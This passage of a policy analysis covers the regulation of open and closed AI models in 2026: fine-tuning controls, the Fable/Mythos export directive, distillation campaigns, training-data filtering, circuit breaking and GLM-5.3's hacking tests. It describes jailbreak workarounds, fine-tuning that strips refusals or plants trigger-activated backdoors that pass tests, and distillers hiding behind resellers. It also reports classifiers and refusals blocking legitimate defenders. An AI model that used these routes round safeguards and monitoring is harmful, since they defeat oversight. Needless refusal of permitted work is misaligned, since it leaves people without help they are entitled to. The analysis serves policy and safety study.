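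The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is potentially much broader. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. Reason magazine argued in November that the ban would criminalise AI that already exists. A ban based on a system's traits could also apply to a start-up that gave an ordinary model one of those traits through fine-tuning or surrounding software. Whether it also applied to hosts and users would depend on how courts read its prohibitions.

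| Proposal | Frontier developer | Start-up | Host | Hospital | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's November plan | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes | If its system has a banned trait | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| House report's limits on Chinese models | No, if American | If it supplies federal or critical services | If it supplies federal or critical services | Possibly | No |

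### Whether a licence for weights would restrict speech

An American law requiring permission to publish weights would also face a free speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, where the government blocks publication instead of punishing unlawful publication afterwards. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections anyway.

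The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required an export licence to publish encryption code online. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. In 2000 a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

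Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because programmers can read source code but nobody can learn much from reading billions of weights directly. A government lawyer would compare weights to a machine part and argue that the law regulates what they do. A researcher could answer that scientists publish weights to share their results and let others check them. Even if a court accepted that weights are speech, it might still uphold a narrow restriction based on their ability to help people build weapons.

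The limits on film censorship offer a model for the safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, go to court to block a film, and prove that the law didn't protect the film. Under a similar rule for model weights, a regulator might have a fixed number of days to test a model, and then it would have to sue or let the developer publish. This would be difficult if a thorough test took longer than a court would allow.

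Moonshot has no First Amendment rights in China, but Americans have a right to receive information from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from overseas. An American who wanted to download Moonshot's K3 might rely on that case. The government could point to the 2025 decision upholding the forced sale of TikTok, in which the Court accepted national security concerns about data collection. That reasoning fits a Chinese company's online service better than a downloaded model, which needn't send any data to China.

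Which actor a law regulates affects how strong the free-speech claim against it is. Rules on how a host secures its servers, or how a hospital uses a model on patients, regulate commercial and professional conduct and have fairly little effect on publishing. Requiring a licence to upload weights affects publishing directly, and a hobbyist who wants to post a fine-tuned model for other researchers may have one of the best claims against that requirement.

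## Controlling modification when the developer keeps the weights

A developer has the most control over modification when customers can reach its model only through its own servers or an authorised cloud company. The developer can check who the customer is, choose which models can be fine-tuned, screen the training data, test the fine-tuned model, monitor its use and withdraw access. In the earlier sum, these measures largely determine *a*, the share of risk from developer-run services that rules can remove.

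### Who can fine-tune what

Checking identity is hard because a developer's direct customer is often a company with thousands of users. OpenAI lets such companies attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that stands for one end user. According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI may restrict or block identifiers linked to suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. The code need not reveal a name, so a blocked user may be able to open a new account and get a new code.

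Anthropic vets customers more strictly for its most capable model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable, which has strong safeguards, to the public, but gave Mythos, which has fewer, only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. A company can vet partners individually, but it can't do the same for hundreds of millions of users.

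Developers also limit which models customers can fine-tune. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared what the main laboratories allowed.

| Developer | Flagship model at the time | Models customers could fine-tune on hosted services |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon's cloud |
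| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Three sizes of GPT-4.1, and o4-mini |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro and four lighter Gemini models |
| xAI | Grok-4 | None listed |

Of these four, only Google let customers fine-tune its flagship. OpenAI has since begun to close its fine-tuning service, which no longer accepts new users, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. A customer quoted an OpenAI email in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* that gave existing customers until 6 January 2027 to start training jobs. Their finished models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Anthropic's offer seems to have changed less, since AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still lists Claude 3 Haiku.

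Closing a fine-tuning service removes one opportunity for misuse, but its honest customers still want specialised models. Some will probably move to open-weight models, where nobody has to screen their data or test the result.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argued in a 2024 policy brief that closed models with a fine-tuning API are "much closer to open-access models in risk profile" than policy debates assumed. This is less true of the leading closed models in 2026, because customers mostly can't fine-tune them. Even with older models that customers can fine-tune, the developer keeps the modified copy on its own servers and can switch it off.

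### Screening the data and testing the result

Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning on its Azure cloud, described two automatic checks in documentation from early 2025. Before training, it scans the customer's data for harms such as hate, violence and self-harm. If the content exceeds a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a list of the categories responsible. After training, Microsoft tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI also runs safety checks on every fine-tuned model.

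These checks sometimes stop harmless work. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, one customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a clean training file as unsafe without explaining why, and another described having a dataset blocked a month after preparing it. These complaints don't show how often mistakes happen, but even an accurate filter would wrongly reject many jobs. Suppose 10 of 10,000 jobs are malicious, and a filter catches nine of them while wrongly rejecting 2 per cent of the rest. It would reject about 200 honest jobs, so about 96 per cent of its rejections would be mistakes. The figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever attackers are rare. Letting customers appeal to a human reviewer would help, but it would add expense.

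Screening fine-tuning data is harder because malicious data is not the only kind that weakens a model's safeguards. In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning could also weaken them, though usually less than a few openly harmful examples did. In their summary for Stanford HAI, they suggest that harmful fine-tuning mostly removes safeguards rather than teaching new bad behaviour. The models they tuned complied with many kinds of dangerous request that were absent from the training data.

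Accidental damage is easy to miss because the model may perform its new task well. A company that fine-tunes a model to answer billing questions will probably test it on those, not on whether it still refuses to help with a weapon. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) makes this point and adds that filtering can't catch data that looks harmless but shifts the model away from its safety training.

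The paper proposes making the model more resistant to harmful fine-tuning before any customer fine-tunes it. Its method, Vaccine-Booster, combines two techniques during safety training. One disturbs the model's internal representations of text, so that it learns to behave safely even when they shift. The other reduces how much harmful training examples would change the weights. The developer does this once, without seeing any customer's data, and customers can then fine-tune as before. This suits a fine-tuning service well, but harmful fine-tuning can still succeed, so the developer still has to test the fine-tuned models.

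Other researchers intervene later, repairing the model after fine-tuning. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes a way to do this with a single example. It points out that an earlier method, Lisa, which mixes safety examples into the customer's training, takes large, carefully prepared datasets and a lot of computation. If the single-example repair proved reliable, a provider could routinely apply it to every customer's model, including those whose owners did not know anything was wrong.

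Deliberate attacks are harder to stop. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that an attacker's dataset can look innocent and that the resulting model can behave well in tests, showing dangerous abilities only in response to a trigger the attacker knows. Data filters and standard tests would miss such an attack, but monitoring the model in use might catch it, because the attacker eventually has to ask the model for something harmful.

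Safety tests also give unstable results after fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 versions of fine-tuned models, made from two base models and two datasets, and found that fine-tuning made safety scores less consistent. It examined details that should matter little, such as the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. If customers can keep trying, an unsafe model may eventually pass by chance. One with a one in ten chance of passing would have a 65 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A provider should therefore test each model several times and treat a run of failed jobs from one account as a warning.

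Unreliable tests also cause trouble for honest customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer reported that one model had passed the company's safety tests and another had failed, though both were trained on the same data with the same seed and settings. According to the reply, OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again.

### Monitoring use and withdrawing access

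Once a model is in use, the developer can respond to suspected abuse in stages. OpenAI may first delay an answer while it runs more checks, and sends nothing if the answer fails them. If it is highly confident of a violation, it can block the individual user, which is better than cutting off the whole company that gave the user access.

Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. A stricter classifier stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This leaves what it calls a "safety margin", so a trick that gets slightly past a classifier may reach only harmless material. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers it.

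Investigators can detect some attacks only by comparing many conversations. In a statement reprinted in Davison (2026), *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension*, Anthropic said it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The company admitted that this policy had a real downside with customers.

### The June 2026 directive

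Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, it received a government order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Khawam describes it as an export control directive from the Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreign person could have the models. Customers had never received the weights, so the order treated access to a hosted model as an export.

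The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because many foreigners live in the United States. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government orders the suspension, and Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
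| 26 June | The government allows Mythos for more than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Public access to Fable begins to return |

The directive is strong evidence that a government can control a closed model through its developer. A single letter to the company stopped the authorised use of two models worldwide, including through the cloud companies that sold access to Fable. No regulator had to identify the customers. Nobody could do the same to Kimi K3, because its weights are on computers that Moonshot doesn't control.

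The collateral damage was also very large. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and that American customers lost access under an order meant for foreigners. The partial reopening suggests a less disruptive design. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos to major companies and government agencies. A list of approved organisations is much easier to enforce than a ban based on nationality, but it leaves out anyone too small or obscure to get on it.

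Whether the danger justified the order is disputed. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got round Fable's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. The technique had Fable identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested on the exploit, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If Anthropic is right, the order took Fable away from its customers while other models still offered the same ability.

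Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange for the end of the controls, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security problems, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use.

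In its June statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, as part of a process set out in statute. Such a process could require the government to explain its concern and consider narrower remedies, such as blocking only hacking tasks. Anthropic complained that the letter it received gave no specific details of the danger.

### The costs of tight access

Privacy is a concern because a developer has to store and sometimes examine everyone's conversations, including those of lawyers, doctors and journalists, to find the few people who misuse a model. Checking nationality would also mean collecting identity documents, and a duty to report malicious activity could turn a developer into an informant for the state. Supporters can reply that banks already check identities and report suspicious payments, and that a law could set short retention periods and restrict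 who reads the data. That answer is reasonable for a model like Mythos, but much less convincing for an old, small model that adds little to what an attacker can already do.

Tight access could also entrench the large developers. In the month before Fable's release, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. A small company would struggle to match that. A developer that controls all modification also decides who can build on its models and for how long, as OpenAI's fine-tuning customers have found. Regulators could reduce these problems by limiting the costly duties to the most capable models and by requiring fair notice before a service closes. Open-weight models also give customers an alternative, which is one reason Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers preserve a mix of open and closed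 models.

The best-supported objection to safeguards is that they block defenders. A request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief. American commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse malicious code during a real attack, and Fable's safety margin makes such refusals more likely by design. Developers answer that they can give trusted defenders fuller access, as Anthropic does with Glasswing. But this helps only organisations that have already been accepted, and a small hospital usually learns that it needs help after an attack has begun. Developers could make these programmes more useful by approving hospitals, utilities and similar bodies in advance, and by keeping staff on call for emergencies.

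Export controls do further harm if they drive users to other suppliers. Tech Policy Press argues that broad restrictions may push people to other jurisdictions and make it harder to see where models are going. Lawfare rejects the assumption that denying rivals access keeps the United States ahead. Truth on the Market would abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims, and argues that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. These are good arguments against bans on whole countries, but they support customer checks and monitoring by developers.

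### Distillation

A model's abilities can also escape without its weights, through distillation. A company sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In the simplest version, training reduces

L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is the stronger model's answer, and p is the probability that the new model gives to that answer. The total falls as the new model becomes more likely to answer as the stronger one did. Companies often use the technique openly to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

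In April 2026 the White House accused foreign actors of distilling American models without permission. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes operations that query closed models millions of times. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI made more detailed accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They accepted that distillation itself is legitimate, but objected to its scale and to the companies' evasion of restrictions and terms of use.

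Buying that much text is cheap compared with training a leading model. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, a billion tokens would cost $20,000. According to the agencies, the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams, spread their requests across several cloud providers, and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide where the requests came from. The simplest customer checks fail against these methods because the requests appear to come from many unrelated, paying customers.

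The agencies backed the White House's earlier accusation that Moonshot had distilled Fable, and said Moonshot used the data to train Kimi K3. Fable was publicly available for about three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Moonshot would have had less than three weeks of access, so it could have used Fable's answers, but only in the last stages of training. The agencies also listed gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled. OpenAI had published that model's weights, so distilling it did not require getting past anyone's access controls.

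China's commerce ministry first responded to the claims about K3 by denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique, noted that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The foreign ministry dismissed the claims as smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). The ministries have a point that distillation is common, but American companies' use of openly published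 Chinese models is little evidence of whether Chinese companies broke the terms of closed ones.

The advisory recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and share what they find with cloud companies and other developers. It also recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This could harm a wrongly flagged customer. A hospital or engineering firm would know to look elsewhere if it were refused an answer, but it wouldn't know to do so if the answer were only slightly worse.

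Safeguards on a closed model may limit what others can distil from it. If Fable refuses hacking requests, its answers contain few good examples of hacking for another model to learn from. That would fit the British and American finding that K3 was much weaker at hacking than other frontier models, although many other differences in training could explain that weakness. A company can also distil a model without copying its safeguards, by dropping the refusals from the training data. If the company then publishes the new model's weights, the original developer's customer checks and monitoring no longer apply, and the only safeguards left are those in the weights.

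## Building safeguards into weights before they are published

In the earlier sum, *b* was the share of risk that developer rules remove from copies the developer does not run. For an open-weight model, most of that share depends on what the developer does before release. After release, the developer cannot update or recall people's copies, or see how they are used. If it finds a serious flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the flawed one can keep it.

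Developers usually build in safeguards by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who download the weights can remove these refusals cheaply. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the open weights of seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Before publishing weights, a developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to resist tampering, or test how dangerous it becomes when malicious users have it. The developer can then release the model in stages or withhold the weights.

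### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold harmful knowledge it has learned. Filtering removes the harmful material from the training data, so the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing knowledge, which is harder than getting a model that already has it to answer.

The main test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text per model. They used the unfiltered text for one model and filtered versions for the others.

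The filter worked in two steps. A simple program searched every document for terms common in papers on dangerous biology, such as "pathogen". About 92 per cent of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and stayed in. A small AI classifier then checked the rest and removed those that dealt with the dangerous topics. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the program had flagged, 8.4 per cent of the main training set.

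To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on harmless topics closely related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the published test, compared with 25 per cent for blind guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also built a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

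The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack for up to 10,000 training steps. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which someone could rent for perhaps $100. They expect good data to be the main obstacle. The test questions and documents they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and text on real weapons would be harder to get. If they are right, filtering works best against people who can rent a computer but lack expertise, and would do much less against a government with its own biologists.

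Filtering also fails if someone gives the model the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well, so a user could supply the missing facts by pasting in the right scientific paper, and a model with a search tool could find the paper itself. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little in such cases because the user could have read the paper. That is true of a single fact, but less so of a project that combines hundreds of papers.

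They also tried adding false information about dangerous biology to the training data to make the models even harder to corrupt. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the models' scores on the dangerous topics often went up.

All these results come from small models that nobody had trained as chatbots or agents. The researchers also say a cleverer attack than theirs might succeed. Even so, no other safeguard for open weights has performed as well under comparable attacks.

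### Training for tamper resistance

A developer can also leave the knowledge in the model and try to make it unreachable. One of the best methods, circuit breaking, changes the internal activity that dangerous text produces. Let h be the original model's activity on a piece of text and h′ the new model's. In simplified form, training reduces

L = ‖h′(harmless) − h(harmless)‖ + max(0, cos(h′(harmful), h(harmful)))

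The harmless term preserves the model's ordinary behaviour. The harmful term reaches zero once the new activity is at right angles to the old, which should scramble whatever the model would have done with the text. Researchers can combine this with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity as an attacker might and trains it to behave safely anyway.

In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering before anyone tampered with the weights. But fine-tuning quickly undid it, even when the training text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics.

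People who modify a model can therefore destroy this kind of safeguard by accident, just as they can weaken trained refusals. Merging models can do the same. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites work on this problem by Hammoud and colleagues, subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch".

Another method, TAR, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it is expensive and delicate. Earlier studies had found that it resisted real attacks poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

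A likely reason for these failures is that training after pretraining changes a model only superficially. O'Brien and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. A little more fine-tuning can bring those abilities back.

Filtering and circuit breaking work better together. The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use dangerous passages that a user supplies, and circuit breaking made the models worse at this. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

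### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried to remove a skill instead of a set of facts. The company had noticed that its models got better at exploiting software flaws as it scaled up the later stages of training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data for an intermediate stage of training and in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. It removed this material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

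Moonshot also tested a version trained with the security material left in, a comparison developers rarely make. The models had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with its normal protections switched on. They had three attempts at each flaw. The version with the security material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models.

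| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

All four percentages fit a test of 21 tasks, though a multiple of 21 would fit too. If there were only 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removal, a difference luck could easily produce. Luck is much less likely to explain why the released model solved ten more tasks than K3. Even if the drop was real, it was modest. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57 points from K3, and the removal reduced that gain by about a sixth.

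Removing the obvious hacking material left most of the hacking ability in place, but filtering could still work for hacking. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so it kept whatever K3 had learned in pretraining, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. Moonshot may also have missed some of the material. A developer that filtered everything might get a bigger drop, but would have to pay for a new pretraining run to find out. The comparison also doesn't show whether the drop would last. Someone with the right data might be able to train the lost skill back in.

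Moonshot said it did not want open weights to push hacking ability beyond what closed models already had, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI tested the model on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where people and models can practise attacks. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's June model on three new ranges, and that neither model completed the hardest one.

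That result fits Moonshot's claim to be a few months behind. But Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, while anyone can download K3.1 Pro. Staying behind the best closed model is a weak limit if the public can't use that model.

### Facts and skills

Filtering worked much better for biology in *Deep Ignorance* than for hacking at Moonshot. The experiments differed in many ways, but the type of ability probably explains part of the gap.

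Earlier researchers had filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of training data, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. One proposed explanation was that a model has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies only to broad tendencies that don't require precise knowledge, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. But a specific scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, and a model that never sees them may never learn it.

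Hacking is different again because it is largely a skill. Someone who exploits a flaw has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does in odd conditions, run it and learn from the errors. Honest programmers use the same skills to fix bugs, so a developer can't remove them all and still sell a good programming model. A model can also improve at hacking through practice, without any documents on the subject, because a computer shows instantly whether an attack worked. This shortcut isn't available in much of biology, where someone has to do the experiment.

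Kimi K3 is a partial counterexample. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weakness at hacking may have come from learning mostly from Claude's filtered answers. If so, missing data can hold back even a general skill. But K3.1 Pro more than doubled K3's score without the security material, so the effect did not last.

Filtering training data looks most promising for rare facts that a model can't work out from everything else it has learned. Some details of how particular pathogens behave may qualify, because scientists discovered them only through difficult experiments. But a much stronger model might infer some of these facts from ordinary biology, and tests on models with 6.9 billion weights can't rule that out. Filtering also makes a model less useful to researchers who need the same facts to develop vaccines.

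Filtering training data would do little to prevent most deepfakes of real people. Leaving out a woman's photographs doesn't protect her if someone can add her face later with an adapter. A developer could try leaving out sexual images instead, but a determined modifier could train the model on those too.

### Testing the worst case

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can make a deliberately dangerous version in private and test it to estimate what attackers could do with them. OpenAI did this before it released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the technique malicious fine-tuning.

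OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats, giving the model a web browser. For hacking, it trained the model to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. It then compared the resulting models with other open and closed models.

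The worst-case versions still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", the level at which its safety policy requires stronger protection. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. An internal safety group reviewed the results, and OpenAI published the ordinary weights but not the worst-case versions.

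Estimating how much harm a model could do once its refusals fail is a better basis for deciding whether to publish its weights than testing how often the finished model refuses. The developer also makes this estimate while it can still change its mind. OpenAI used its own training methods, which are better than most attackers could manage, so its estimate should be fairly cautious.

The test's estimate of risk will not stay cautious forever, because a year later attackers can use better training methods and better surrounding software on the same weights. A small developer may also be unable to run the test well, and OpenAI was judging its own product. A law could address those last two problems by having a public institute run or check the test.

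### GLM-5.3

In September 2026 Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a powerful open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai had already released. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had five months earlier judged too dangerous for general release.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports two tests of how well AI models can attack software. In one, the models had to build a complete working attack from a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent). A gap that small could be chance. The other test had 100 tasks, each requiring the model to take full control of an open-source program. GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4 per cent and Mythos Preview at 6 per cent, while GLM-5.2,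 GLM-5.3's predecessor, scored zero.

A 12 per cent success rate is more useful to an attacker than it sounds, because software can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 12 per cent chance of success, there would be a 72 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The real figure is probably lower, since a model may succeed on some flaws nearly every time and on others never.

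An Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, a smaller version of the model turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack for about $20 of computing.

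GLM-5.3 refused more than 90 per cent of clearly harmful requests. After Anthropic removed its safeguards, it refused only 2 to 12 per cent and did just as well on science questions as before. Fasano and colleagues add that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison isn't quite like-for-like, because some of the techniques need a degree of control that Claude's customers don't have, though that lack of control is also the main security advantage of a closed model.

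Anthropic competes with Z.ai and releases no open weights, so it stands to gain if governments become more wary of them. Vonk notes that Anthropic ends its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Independent tests support the main finding but make the model look less exceptional. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far at hacking, but clearly weaker than the best American models. On CAISI's version of the browser test, which gives partial credit and counts the best of three attempts, GLM-5.3 scored 61 per cent and the best American model 100 per cent. Kimi K3 had scored 32 per cent on the same benchmark, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

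Z.ai's account agrees with Anthropic's about the direction of change. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that hacking ability developed faster than the company expected. According to the card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from later training. This makes worst-case testing difficult, because anyone assessing GLM-5.2 before release would have had to match Z.ai's later training to find out what the model could become. A modifier with enough computing power and skill might have made similar gains from the published weights of GLM-5.2.

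### Releasing in stages, or not at all

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners could use the model at first, in controlled environments. Moonshot took a similar but less restrictive approach with K3.1 Pro, offering it through its apps and API for about 12 days before publishing the weights.

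A staged release gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. It also lets the developer watch how people use the model while the model can still be withdrawn. A developer that has waited too long can still publish, but it cannot undo publication, so even an expensive delay is worthwhile if there is a good chance of learning something.

Suppose a model would bring its users 100 units of benefit, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it has a hidden ability that would cause 1,000 units of harm. Publishing the weights immediately has an expected value of 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. Delaying publication for testing would reduce the benefit to 90 units, but the tests would reveal the ability half the time if it exists, and the developer would then withhold the weights. The expected value of waiting is 0.975 × 90 − 0.025 × 1,000, or about 63. If the tests could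 not find the ability, it would be only 40. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why good tests are more valuable than a fixed waiting period.

Two weeks is short for either purpose. Z.ai used some of the time to add protection. A news report by Baptista and Chen describes systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights, and Anthropic found it easy to undo. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

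Withholding the weights is the most reliable measure because an attacker has no copy to modify, unless someone steals one. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from commercial release. Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to the model through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Someone then has to fix each flaw, and everyone affected has to install the fix.

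Z.ai objects that withholding Mythos Preview puts powerful defensive tools in the hands of a few companies. It argues that smaller security teams and open-source maintainers, who often have the least money for security, need them too. Anthropic's decision also did not bind other developers. Z.ai published the weights of a model with similar abilities at the end of August, so the defenders Anthropic chose had a head start of less than five months.

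## Estimating how long a restricted capability stays restricted

A supporter of developer-focused oversight can accept that head starts will be short, as with Mythos Preview, and still think the rules are worthwhile. On this view, a dangerous ability appears first in a few guarded models, then in open-weight models, and finally in models that run on cheap hardware. Rules on developers cover the guarded models and may delay the open ones, which gives everyone else time to prepare. The value of the rules depends on how long the delay lasts and whether people use that time.

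### Measuring the lag

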